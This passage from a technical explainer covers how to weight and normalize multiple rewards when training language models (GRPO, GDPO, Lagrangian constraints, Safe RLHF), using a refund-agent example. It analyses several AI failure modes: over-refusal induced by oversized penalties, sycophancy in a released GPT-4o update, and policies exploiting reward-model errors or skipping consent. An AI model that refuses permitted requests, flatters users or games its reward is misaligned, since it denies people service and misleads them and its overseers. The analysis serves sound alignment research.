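There are 18 to 23 features, depending on the type of response. To fit the weights, the team had a model write four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that deserves a refusal, these could be a perfect refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and one reply with the forbidden content. The written policy determines their order. The fit then minimizes a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs in which reply *a* should outrank reply *b*:

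$$L(w) = \mathrm{mean}\,\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(b) - R_{\text{tot}}(a)\bigr)$$

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better reply scores at least one point higher than the other. Because there are so few weights, the fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Suppose the shop uses this method to find λ and ranks A, B and D above C. The loss on those three pairs reaches zero at λ = 1.75, where C earns −0.80, one point less than D. If the shop ranked only A and B above C, λ = 1.45 would be enough. Someone still has to decide whether a refusal is better than an unauthorized refund, but that is easier to discuss than whether λ should be 1.45 or 1.75. If a new judge gave C a higher score, refitting would raise λ.

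Before any reinforcement learning, the team tested the reward on held-out replies and counted how often a flawed reply outranked the ideal one. On requests the model should answer, this happened in 33% of comparisons with the smallest grader and 1.5% with the largest. About 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

Any developer can take this precaution, but it compares replies only with the ideal one, so it would confirm that A outranks C but not that D outranks C. The team also used the same rules and grader to help select the synthetic replies, so the test can miss errors that the grader makes consistently.

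### Did fitting help?

In the main experiment, the team trained large models in three ways. Team members then labelled the replies without knowing which model had written them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Training | No unsafe content | No over-refusal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
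| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The lead over the helpfulness-only model is small, at 1.3 points with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The lead over the human-labelled model is clearer, but it depends on F1 treating unsafe replies and over-refusals alike. Rule Based Rewards produced 2.7 points more unsafe content than the human-labelled model and 12.3 points less over-refusal. If both kinds of request were equally common, a developer who considers an unsafe reply more than 4.5 times as bad as an over-refusal would prefer the human-labelled model.

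The human-labelled model also shows how a balance can arise without anyone choosing it. Its first version refused every harmless request in the team's test. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the reward model's training data included a refusal as a bad example, so it scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up 1% of that training data. The researchers had to add examples of bad refusals by hand to get a usable baseline, whereas with explicit rules they could have penalized refusals directly.

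Further experiments used medium-sized policies and an automatic grader. The hand-set versions gave each of the five classes of reply a fixed weight, from 1 for ideal to −1 for disallowed content, and the ×10 version multiplied these weights by ten.

| Reward | No unsafe content | No over-refusal | F1 | Refusals in ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.1 | 76.7% |
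| Hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 93.1 | 2.9% |
| Hand-set weights ×10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 92.9 | 67.5% |
| Rules without the reward model | 94.1% | 91.3% | 92.7 | 74.4% |

The fitted weights have the best F1, but they lead the hand-set ones by about a point, roughly the standard error. Hand-set weights made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The clearest difference is in style, where the same hand-set weights failed at their original scale but worked fairly well when multiplied by ten. At the original scale, an ideal refusal scored only two-thirds of a point higher than a clumsy one, and differences in the helpfulness model's scores probably outweighed that gap. Fitting avoids this mistake because the loss includes the reward model's scores.

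Removing the helpfulness model on safety prompts slightly increased over-refusal. Larger graders reduced over-refusal while leaving safety about the same, apparently because the policy mostly learned to refuse when trained with small graders. This is a reason to measure over-refusal separately, since safety measurements alone would not show the benefit of a larger grader.

### Editing the weights after the fit

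OpenAI's researchers fitted their weights to rankings that followed from a written policy. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) instead fitted weights to an AI's preferences and then edited those weights. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 rubric items and fitted weights for the 89 most relevant to their experiments. Each model they planned to train scored and ranked candidate replies itself, guided by the constitution.

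For Gemma 3 12B, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward encouraged the model to tell users what they wanted to hear, although the constitution discourages this. An ordinary reward model can contain the same incentive without anyone noticing, but here the researchers could read the weight and replace it with a penalty. After that change, the trained models' ratings of poems, arguments and mathematical solutions depended much less on whether the user claimed to like the work. The researchers also repeated the fit without allowing negative weights on desirable behaviours or positive weights on undesirable ones. The results were similar, and this constraint would be a sensible safeguard for the consent rule.

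Editing a weight doesn't remove the underlying trade-off. When the researchers raised the weight on helpfulness, all three of their models became more helpful and more harmful. Their training method also optimized the reward less aggressively than reinforcement learning does. They picked the highest-scoring reply from a fixed set and fine-tuned the model on it, so the model couldn't search for new replies that exploit the reward. It is an open question whether edited weights remain as predictable under reinforcement learning.

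### Weights that change during training

A developer can also turn a term on late. *DeepSeek-R1* used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 training steps. This limits how long the policy can exploit the reward model's errors, much like stopping early on the curve that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. The paper reports a run in which the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. That result is a good reason to keep the period short, but it doesn't show how many steps other developers should use.

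DeepSeek added its language term directly to the reward rather than scheduling it this way. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the term kept the language consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more. The term also made coding slightly worse, which DeepSeek accepted because people find the output easier to read.

The late schedule suits a model whose rules measure the main goal, correct answers. The refund agent could learn to refuse every customer during 1,300 steps of training on the consent rule alone, and the judge would have only 400 steps to correct this. The shop would need the judge from the start, or at least a second rule that rewards resolving the complaint.

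*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a schedule that introduces rubric criteria one at a time. The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. This gives the policy a clear signal on each new criterion while still rewarding it for meeting the old ones. But if consent were the first criterion, its weight would fall from 100% to under 6% once ten criteria were in use.

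Some recent methods use the rollouts to determine how much each criterion matters. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out that the fixed points assigned to a criterion express how much it should count, not how well it separates the current rollouts. They borrow a statistical model from educational testing, where some exam questions reveal more about a student's ability than others, and use it to infer one quality score from the whole pattern of verdicts. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this raised the average score on rubric criteria by 1.7 points over GRPO. *MatrixReward* (2026) lists related methods, including POW3R, which moves weight between criteria according to how much the rollouts differ, and SA-MRPO, which reduces the influence of objectives that have leveled off near their maximum.

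These methods make sense for teaching general quality but seem risky for a safety rule. The testing model assumes that all criteria reflect one underlying quality, but an agent can easily write a charming reply and still fail to record consent. Reducing the weight of a nearly perfect objective is also a problem. Once the agent obtains consent in almost every rollout, the penalty for a violation would shrink, and the agent could start skipping consent again. Constrained training instead raises the penalty when violations become too frequent.

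### When a new term upsets the balance

Large developers seldom disclose how they balance their rewards. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that technical reports often only partly document their rubric-like criteria. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a rare public account of a balance that failed.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting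 sycophancy.

This can happen without anyone lowering an existing weight. Suppose the shop sets λ = 0.5, so that C earns 0.45 and B earns 0.50. The shop then adds a small bonus for customer ratings, which gives C 0.03 more than B because customers like instant refunds. It also adds a small bonus for speed, which favours C by another 0.03. B stays ahead when the shop tests either bonus alone, but with both, C leads by 0.01, although λ hasn't changed.

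OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up ratings as the new reward.

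The account doesn't give the weights or report a run without the ratings, so the new reward is a plausible cause but not a proven one. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release. The ranking check from Rule Based Rewards could give an earlier warning if developers repeated it on the total reward after every change. The shop would have to include C among its test replies and track how far B leads it. After the first bonus, it would have seen that lead shrink from 0.05 to 0.02, which a check of the order alone would have missed.

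## Why does a weight not always do what it says?

GRPO normalizes each reward using the mean and standard deviation of its group, so a large penalty on one rollout changes the advantages of all the others. The table shows the refund agent's four rollouts under the weighted sum $r = q - \lambda v$, with a moderate and a very large penalty.

| Rollout | Reward, λ = 1 | Advantage, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 10 | Advantage, λ = 10 |
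|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good service) | 0.80 | +1.37 | 0.80 | +0.65 |
| B (mediocre service) | 0.50 | +0.43 | 0.50 | +0.58 |
| C (consent skipped) | −0.05 | −1.29 | −9.05 | −1.73 |
| D (immediate refusal) | 0.20 | −0.51 | 0.20 | +0.50 |

The rewards of A, B and D are the same in both cases, but the larger penalty lowers the group's mean to −1.89 and raises its standard deviation from 0.32 to 4.14. The refusal is now well above average, and training reinforces it almost as strongly as good service.

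An oversized penalty can therefore teach the agent to refuse. In this group, λ must be above 0.75 to rank C below D, but D's advantage turns positive once λ exceeds 1.65, so the usable range is fairly narrow. The fitted weight of 1.75, which put C a full point below every compliant rollout, is just outside that range, so it ranks the rollouts correctly but still reinforces D. Larger groups allow a larger penalty, because one violation moves the mean less. With one violation among 16 rollouts of the same average quality, the upper limit is 6.6.

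Conversely, a rule contributes nothing to a group in which every rollout passes it, just as a fixed penalty contributes nothing when every rollout breaks it. If the agent skips consent in 5% of its rollouts, 81% of groups of four contain no violation, and the judge's scores alone determine those updates. This is harmless for the refund agent, since the judge gives refusals low scores. For the same reason, an oversized penalty does most of its damage early in training, when violations are common.

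### Normalizing each reward separately

*GDPO* (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization), by Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), proposes normalizing each reward before adding them up. It starts with an example of two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, so each rollout's total is 0, 1 or 2. GRPO gives the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2 (using the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts). A rollout that earns both rewards therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that earns only one.

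GDPO calculates an advantage for each reward *k* within the group and then takes a weighted sum:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

In the example, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41. A final step normalizes these sums over the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

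The paper's next example doesn't work. Three rollouts score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives all three zero advantage. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. But each rollout scores 1 on exactly one reward, so its two normalized scores are equal and opposite, and they cancel when the weights are equal. Normalizing the rewards separately can recover this kind of difference only if the weights differ or there are more than two rewards.

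The team first tested the method on tool calling. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on 4,000 examples with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward from −3 to 3. They averaged the results over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a tool-use benchmark.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
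| 1.5B, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B, untrained | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Dropping the division by the standard deviation is a simpler change that also gives totals of 0 and 1 smaller advantages than totals of 0 and 2, but the model trained this way never learned the format. A likely reason is the difference in scale between the two rewards. When rollouts differ only in format, ordinary GRPO scales that difference up to full size, but without the division it stays small next to correctness differences of up to 6 points. This mismatch also makes GDPO's lead harder to interpret, because normalizing the rewards separately raises the effective weight of format. The team didn't run GRPO with the two rewards rescaled to the same range, which would have shown whether the lead comes from separate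 normalization itself or from the extra weight on format.

The mathematics experiments avoid this problem because both rewards are 0 or 1. One is for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, the accuracy and the share of answers over the limit were:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
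| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

GDPO did better on both measures for all three models, though training lowered every model's accuracy on AIME. With the two larger models, the methods differed by less than a point in accuracy on the four easier benchmarks, and GRPO was often slightly ahead. GDPO's clearest advantage is stability. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

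### When lowering a weight changes little

In these runs, both methods reached an almost perfect length reward within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped at first. A developer who cares more about correctness would lower the length weight. Liu and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the correctness weight at 1. They also tried conditioning, in which a short answer earned the length reward only if it was correct. Each cell gives AIME accuracy and the share of answers over the limit.

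| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Without conditioning, cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. The team attributes this to the model maximizing the easier reward first, whatever its weight. In GRPO, this may happen because of how rewards are normalized. If all 16 attempts at a hard problem are wrong, their rewards differ only by length, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the length weight, so a weight of 0.25 pushes towards short answers exactly as hard as a weight of 1.

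Conditioning removes that push, since wrong answers earn nothing for being short. Changing the weight then had a visible effect. With GRPO, the share of long answers rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell, and accuracy rose by 3.5 points. With GDPO on AIME, the share jumped to 31.9% at the first reduction and then barely moved, while accuracy showed no trend. At about 30% long answers, though, GDPO was around three to four points more accurate than GRPO.

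The refund shop should be careful about copying this method. Making the reward for a requirement conditional weakened that requirement, which is why far more answers ran over the limit. If the shop treated consent as the easy reward and gave it only when the reply was good, an agent could skip consent in a poor conversation without losing any reward. The shop should instead reward quality only when the agent has obtained consent.

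*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an image-captioning experiment at Apple, counted a caption's writing-quality score toward the reward only if the caption was between half and twice the length of a reference. Compared with a penalty that grew with the length error, this rule raised a question-answering measure of usefulness from 72.7 to 75.3 and improved a head-to-head preference score from −33.0 to −19.0. Correctness and coverage were about the same (52.0 against 52.7). Without the lower limit, captions shrank to 80 tokens and the correctness score fell to 39.4.

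### Back to the four rollouts

The table applies separate normalization to the refund example. It leaves out the batch step, which only rescales the results.

| Rollout | Quality alone | Rule alone | Equal weights | Rule weight doubled | Quality compared among compliant rollouts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.65 | +0.58 | +1.23 | +1.81 | +1.80 |
| B | −0.39 | +0.58 | +0.19 | +0.76 | +0.58 |
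| C | +1.17 | −1.73 | −0.56 | −2.29 | −1.73 |
| D | −1.43 | +0.58 | −0.85 | −0.28 | −0.65 |

With equal weights, the unauthorized refund still ranks above the refusal. Doubling the rule's weight reverses their order but leaves the refusal's advantage negative. Any rule weight between about 1.13 and 2.48 would have the same two effects.

The shop has to apply this weight after normalization. Raising the penalty inside the rule term from 1 to 10 has no effect, because C's rule advantage is −1.73 either way. That protects the shop from the oversized penalty at the start of this section, but it also means that the numbers written into a reward function no longer set the exchange rate. Within a group, adding the two normalized terms with weight *w* on the rule gives the same ranking as a plain weighted sum with

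$$\lambda = w\,\frac{\sigma_q}{\sigma_v}$$

where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_v$ are the standard deviations of the quality scores and the violation flags. For the four rollouts and *w* = 1, λ is 0.67. Now suppose four replies are nearly equally good, at 0.80, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.78, and the one at 0.81 skipped consent. Then λ falls to 0.026, and the violation ranks above the compliant reply that the judge scored 0.03 lower. *RAGEN-2* (2026) gives the general version of this problem for GRPO, proving that dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies the noise in an update.

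Doubling the rule's weight is enough to stop any violation from outranking a compliant rollout in groups of four. The weight needed to guarantee this in a group of *G* rollouts is $\sqrt{G/2}$. For groups of 16 that is about 2.8, although only an extreme group would need that much.

The last column of the table instead compares quality only among the rollouts that obeyed the rule. *SLIC* (2026), on training small models to improve analog circuits, does this because failed designs with a constant penalty can otherwise dominate the variance and hide the differences between working ones. It normalizes validity over all the candidates and performance only over those the simulator could measure. With equal weights, this puts the refund agent's rollouts in the order the shop wants, because C gets no credit for its excellent reply and D has the lowest quality of the three that remain.

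*PAPO* (2026) adopted the same design after an earlier attempt failed. That attempt added a rubric score directly to a reward for correct answers. Overlong wrong answers picked up some rubric credit, normalization could turn that credit into a positive advantage, and answers grew longer until accuracy collapsed. The repaired version compares rubric scores only among correct answers. A group with only one compliant rollout therefore gives no quality signal, but the rule still separates that rollout from the others.

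### A guardrail with rare, large penalties

AdaGuard, a model from the bank Capital One, checks a user's message against a list of written policies and gives a verdict on each. It can skip explaining its reasoning when a case looks easy. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (*ADAGUARD*, 2026) trained it with three reward terms, for format, correct verdicts and choosing sensibly when to reason. The format term is at most 1 and drops to −1.5 if, for example, a program can't parse the output or finds no verdicts in it.

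The team adopted GDPO because these penalties are rare but large, and under ordinary GRPO the term that varies most in a group dominates the update. Normalizing each term separately gives it what they call an equal-variance "vote". This is reasonable when formatting varies independently of correctness and reasoning. It helps less when an output can't be parsed, because the correctness and reasoning terms then also drop to −1.5.

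Suppose three valid outputs score 1, 0.6 and 0.2 for correctness, a fourth can't be parsed, and format and reasoning are otherwise perfect. The gap between the best and worst valid outputs is 11% of the gap between the best output and the unparseable one under GRPO, and 12% under GDPO with equal weights. Both methods reinforce the output that scored 0.2. Comparing correctness only among valid outputs, as in *SLIC*, would discourage that output.

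AdaGuard's use of a learned judge is more original. GPT-OSS-120B rates the written reasoning, and the rating multiplies the correctness score for that verdict by up to 1.5. Two limits stop good writing from earning too much:

- If the verdict is wrong, poor reasoning makes the penalty worse, but good reasoning can't reduce it.
- If the model would have been right without reasoning, the multiplier can't exceed 1. Otherwise a well-written but unnecessary explanation could score 1.5, against 1.0 for correctly skipping it.

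To check whether reasoning was necessary, the team samples another verdict without it. Reasoning that corrects a wrong verdict earns 1.5 before the multiplier, and reasoning that spoils a right one is penalized 1.25. Without this comparison, the model was reasoning about nearly every policy within about 60 steps. With the comparison and the judge, it reasoned about 37% of policies and scored 80.0 F1, about the same as when it always reasoned. With the comparison but no judge, it scored 78.1. Kazemi Rad and colleagues didn't train a version with ordinary GRPO, so AdaGuard is evidence for these reward terms but not for GDPO.

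### Do equal votes help?

The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls GDPO essential when rewards have very different scales or variances. Independent results are more mixed. The strongest support comes from *BalCapRL*, where an LLM scored captions for precision, coverage and writing. Training with each score normalized separately raised the correctness measure from 43.3 to 52.0, while summing them before normalizing lowered it to 38.0 and made the captions shorter than the untrained model's.

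Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, found a much smaller advantage for GDPO over GRPO on programming tasks with seven reward terms. Across four benchmarks, the two were within 0.2 points of each other for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at 7 billion. Their own method beat the better of the two by 0.8 to 2.6 points at every size. It keeps GRPO's balance between rewards within a group and changes only the number that divides the whole group's advantages, using the correlations between rewards instead of their variances. So at least some of the benefit that people attribute to rebalancing may come from how strongly each group counts in the update. This method wouldn't help a shop that had set λ to 10, because the refusal would still be above the mean.

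In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) describes GDPO as an idea that failed. The runs were small, so this is only weak evidence against the method.

Another objection is that a reward keeps its full weight even when it is nearly at its maximum. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GDPO ranks a less correct answer higher because its format is slightly better, although the format reward is already close to its maximum. The paper's method, SA-MRPO, multiplies each reward's weight by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where *s* is how close the reward's batch average is to its maximum. It beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons, mostly with one training run per configuration. But with γ = 1 and 98% compliance, the consent rule would keep only 2% of its weight, and the violation in the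 refund example would again get the highest advantage. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't guarantee that the model keeps what it has already learned.

Other proposals correct in conflicting directions. *MO-GRPO* (2025) uses the rewards' variances to make them all contribute evenly, after finding that GRPO can improve one objective at the expense of the rest. *DVAO* (2026) gives more weight to rewards that vary more within a group and treats low variance as noise. A rarely broken safety rule has low variance, so *DVAO* would tend to reduce its weight.

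The most relevant test for the shop is in dementia care. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a 9-billion-parameter caregiver agent with a simulated patient. An LLM judge flagged serious safety violations, such as endorsing something dangerous. The agent committed violations in 11.5% of test conversations when trained with GRPO and 7.6% when trained with GDPO, which also raised the quality-of-care score from 0.67 to 0.74. But safety was still only one of several rewards, so good care could outweigh a violation.

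The team then took safety out of the sum. A conversation with a violation lost its whole performance advantage and got a fixed negative one instead:

$$A_i = \mathbf{1}[c_i = 0]\,A_i^{\text{perf}} - \lambda c_i$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. This change alone cut violations from 7.6% to 2.8%, while quality fell from 0.74 to 0.72. Changing the normalization and the feedback on each turn as well brought violations down to 2.1% and raised quality to 0.82. Because λ is applied after normalization, a large value no longer makes refusals look good by comparison. However, λ must exceed the worst score a compliant conversation can get, or a violation could still rank above a clumsy but compliant conversation.

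## Can a rule be a constraint instead of a penalty?

The refund shop can't easily say how many points of service quality one missing consent is worth, but it may know how many missing consents it can tolerate. A constraint lets the shop state that limit directly. With *q* for the judge's score and *v* for the violation flag, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[q] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[v] \le d$$

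where π is the policy, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its rollouts and *d* is the limit, say 2% of conversations.

### How training finds the penalty

The usual way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method. It turns the limit back into a penalty, but one whose size λ, the multiplier, changes during training:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[q] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[v] - d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

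Training alternates between two steps. With λ fixed, the algorithm updates the policy to increase *L*. The term λ*d* doesn't depend on the policy, so this is ordinary training on $q - \lambda v$. The algorithm then changes λ to decrease *L*. The slope of *L* with respect to λ is $d - \mathbb{E}[v]$, so a downhill step of size η gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{violation rate} - d)\bigr)$$

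Suppose 8% of the latest rollouts skip consent, the limit is 2% and η is 5. Then λ rises by 5 × (0.08 − 0.02) = 0.3.

The multiplier lags behind the agent's behaviour. If the violation rate then falls to 5%, 2% and 0% in successive steps, λ rises to 0.95, stays there and drops only to 0.85. The penalty is therefore highest when the agent has already reached the limit. λ can fall by at most 0.1 per step, but if it falls below 0.15, the excellent reply without consent (C) earns more than good service with consent (A), and violations return. A smaller η makes these swings gentler but leaves the agent over the limit for longer.

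A single value of λ solves the problem under the conditions assumed in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026): the scores are fixed and bounded, a KL penalty with weight β discourages moving away from the starting model, and at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. For a given λ, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{(q - \lambda v)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. Raising λ never raises the violation rate. If the refund agent initially produces A and C equally often and β is 0.1, the share of C is 50% at λ = 0.15 and 2% at λ = 0.54. Chittepu and colleagues find λ by binary search on a small set of prompts, then use the combined score to choose among the responses of a model they don't retrain. The result depends on those prompts resembling the ones the model will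 later receive.

In this theory, the constrained solution is the same as the best policy for a weighted sum with the right λ, so the constraint finds that weight but doesn't improve the trade-off. If violations raise the judge's score enough for the limit to matter, the best policy also uses the whole allowance, and a shop that permits 2% should expect a violation rate of 2%. The multiplier λ then measures how quickly the objective would improve if the shop relaxed the limit. At λ = 0.54, relaxing it by one percentage point would improve the objective by only about 0.005.

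### What a limit of 2% permits

An average limit permits individual violations, and they may all affect the same group. If 2% of customers write in Welsh, the agent could skip consent with all of them and still meet the limit. A rule with no exceptions needs a different design.

The limit also applies only to violations that the check reports. If the check catches half of them, a reported rate of 2% means a real rate of 4%. False alarms are worse. Suppose the check flags 10% of the customers the agent serves properly, but never flags a refusal. Even an agent that always obtains consent must then refuse at least 80% of customers to meet the 2% limit, and λ will keep rising until it does. A moderate fixed weight would at least bound the pressure to refuse.

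If a learned model supplies the cost signal, the policy can also meet the limit by exploiting that model's errors. A rising multiplier makes exploiting those errors more rewarding.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) brought the method to language models. Crowdworkers labeled answers as safe or unsafe and ranked them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful answers positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

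In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) first require every response to have a cost of at most zero, then relax the constraint to apply only to the average cost. They explain that the stricter version is hard to solve with neural networks because it covers every possible response.

However, the average of such scores is not a violation rate. If nine answers score −1 and one scores +8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero even though a tenth of the answers are harmful. Dai and colleagues tightened the limit to −3 in later rounds, but that number gives little indication of how many harmful answers they would tolerate. To set a limit on the rate of harmful answers, a developer needs a yes-or-no flag for each answer.

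To keep the multiplier λ stable, the team updated log λ using a moving average of the cost. They also divided each policy update by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier wouldn't make the steps too big.

Over three rounds of training, the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the answers more helpful. Some of this improvement probably came from the fresh labels and adversarial prompts that the team collected between rounds. A comparison with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, better isolates the multiplier's effect. With GPT-4 as the evaluator, very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced but still did worse than *Safe RLHF*. In theory the right fixed weight should do as well, so either none of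 the seven was close to it or changing the weight during training helped in a way the theory doesn't capture.

### A fixed penalty that stops at the limit

Two years later, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, dropped the changing multiplier. They argue that it makes training unstable and that its guarantees hold only for an average over training iterations, not for the final model. Their objective uses a fixed λ but applies it only to the excess over the limit:

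$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c] - d\bigr)$$

Here *r* is the helpfulness reward and *c* is the cost. An ordinary weighted sum keeps training the agent to reduce violations even when they are already rare, but with this formula the penalty disappears once violations fall to the limit. If the refund agent breaks a rule in a batch with a 1% violation rate, it receives no penalty, and the judge's score may reinforce the violation.

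The paper proves that if rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in absolute value and $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\epsilon$, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ and is at least as helpful as the best policy that stays within the limit. The proof also assumes that rewards aren't negative. If they can be, the same argument requires $\lambda \ge 2R_{\max}/\epsilon$.

With quality scores between 0 and 1, keeping the refund agent within one percentage point of its limit would require λ = 100. Almost all of each update would then go toward reducing violations when the agent was over the limit, and none of it would when the agent was under. Pandit and colleagues use a more moderate λ, chosen by trial, so the theorem may not give a tight bound for the models they trained. The method still needs tuning, because when they set λ to 30, every response was safe according to their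 cost model but many became much less helpful.

They also replaced the cost model with one trained only on safe and unsafe labels. Training on rankings makes a model treat one of two harmless answers as more harmful, and comparisons quickly outnumber labels (five answers need five labels but form ten pairs). On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF data, the old cost model flagged 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe, while the new one flagged 22. The old model caught all 534 unsafe answers, and the new one missed 8. The old model's accuracy was therefore 58% on these examples, whereas Dai and colleagues had reported 85% to 96% for theirs. The two teams may have used different cut-offs or versions.

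To separate the two changes, the researchers trained a policy with each combination and had people judge its responses.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Changing multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Old | Fixed, above the limit only | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Changing multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed, above the limit only | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Replacing the cost model alone raised safety by 11.3 points, while the fixed penalty alone raised it by 6.3, so a developer with a poor check should probably fix the check first. The fixed penalty added much more once the new cost model was in place. This is encouraging, but the test prompts and the cost model's training examples both came from the team's own curated dataset. In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, human evaluators preferred the new method to Safe RLHF less decisively, with win rates of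 59.5% for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness.

### Making the system prompt a constraint

A shop often gives its agent rules in a system prompt, the operator's instructions that precede the customer's message. *HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) made compliance with the system prompt the constraint and usefulness to the user the objective. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave each response two scores from 0 to 1, one for compliance without considering the user's request and one for usefulness without considering the system prompt. The multiplier on the compliance constraint rises when average compliance is below 0.7 and falls when it is above.

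Like GDPO, HIPO normalizes each score within its group before weighting it. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that normalizing before adding the rewards also keeps the multiplier steadier than adding them first. The trade-off between the scores still varies from group to group, but the multiplier can partly compensate because it keeps rising while average compliance is too low.

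The researchers trained five models on 1,800 pairs of system and user prompts, half of them in conflict. In one conflicting pair, the user asks for a direct answer although the system prompt allows the model to reply only with questions. On conflicting test prompts, the scores for compliance and usefulness were:

| Model | Before training | Compliance reward only | Usefulness reward only | HIPO |
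|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.22 | 0.49 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 / 0.32 | 0.76 / 0.24 | 0.51 / 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.64 |
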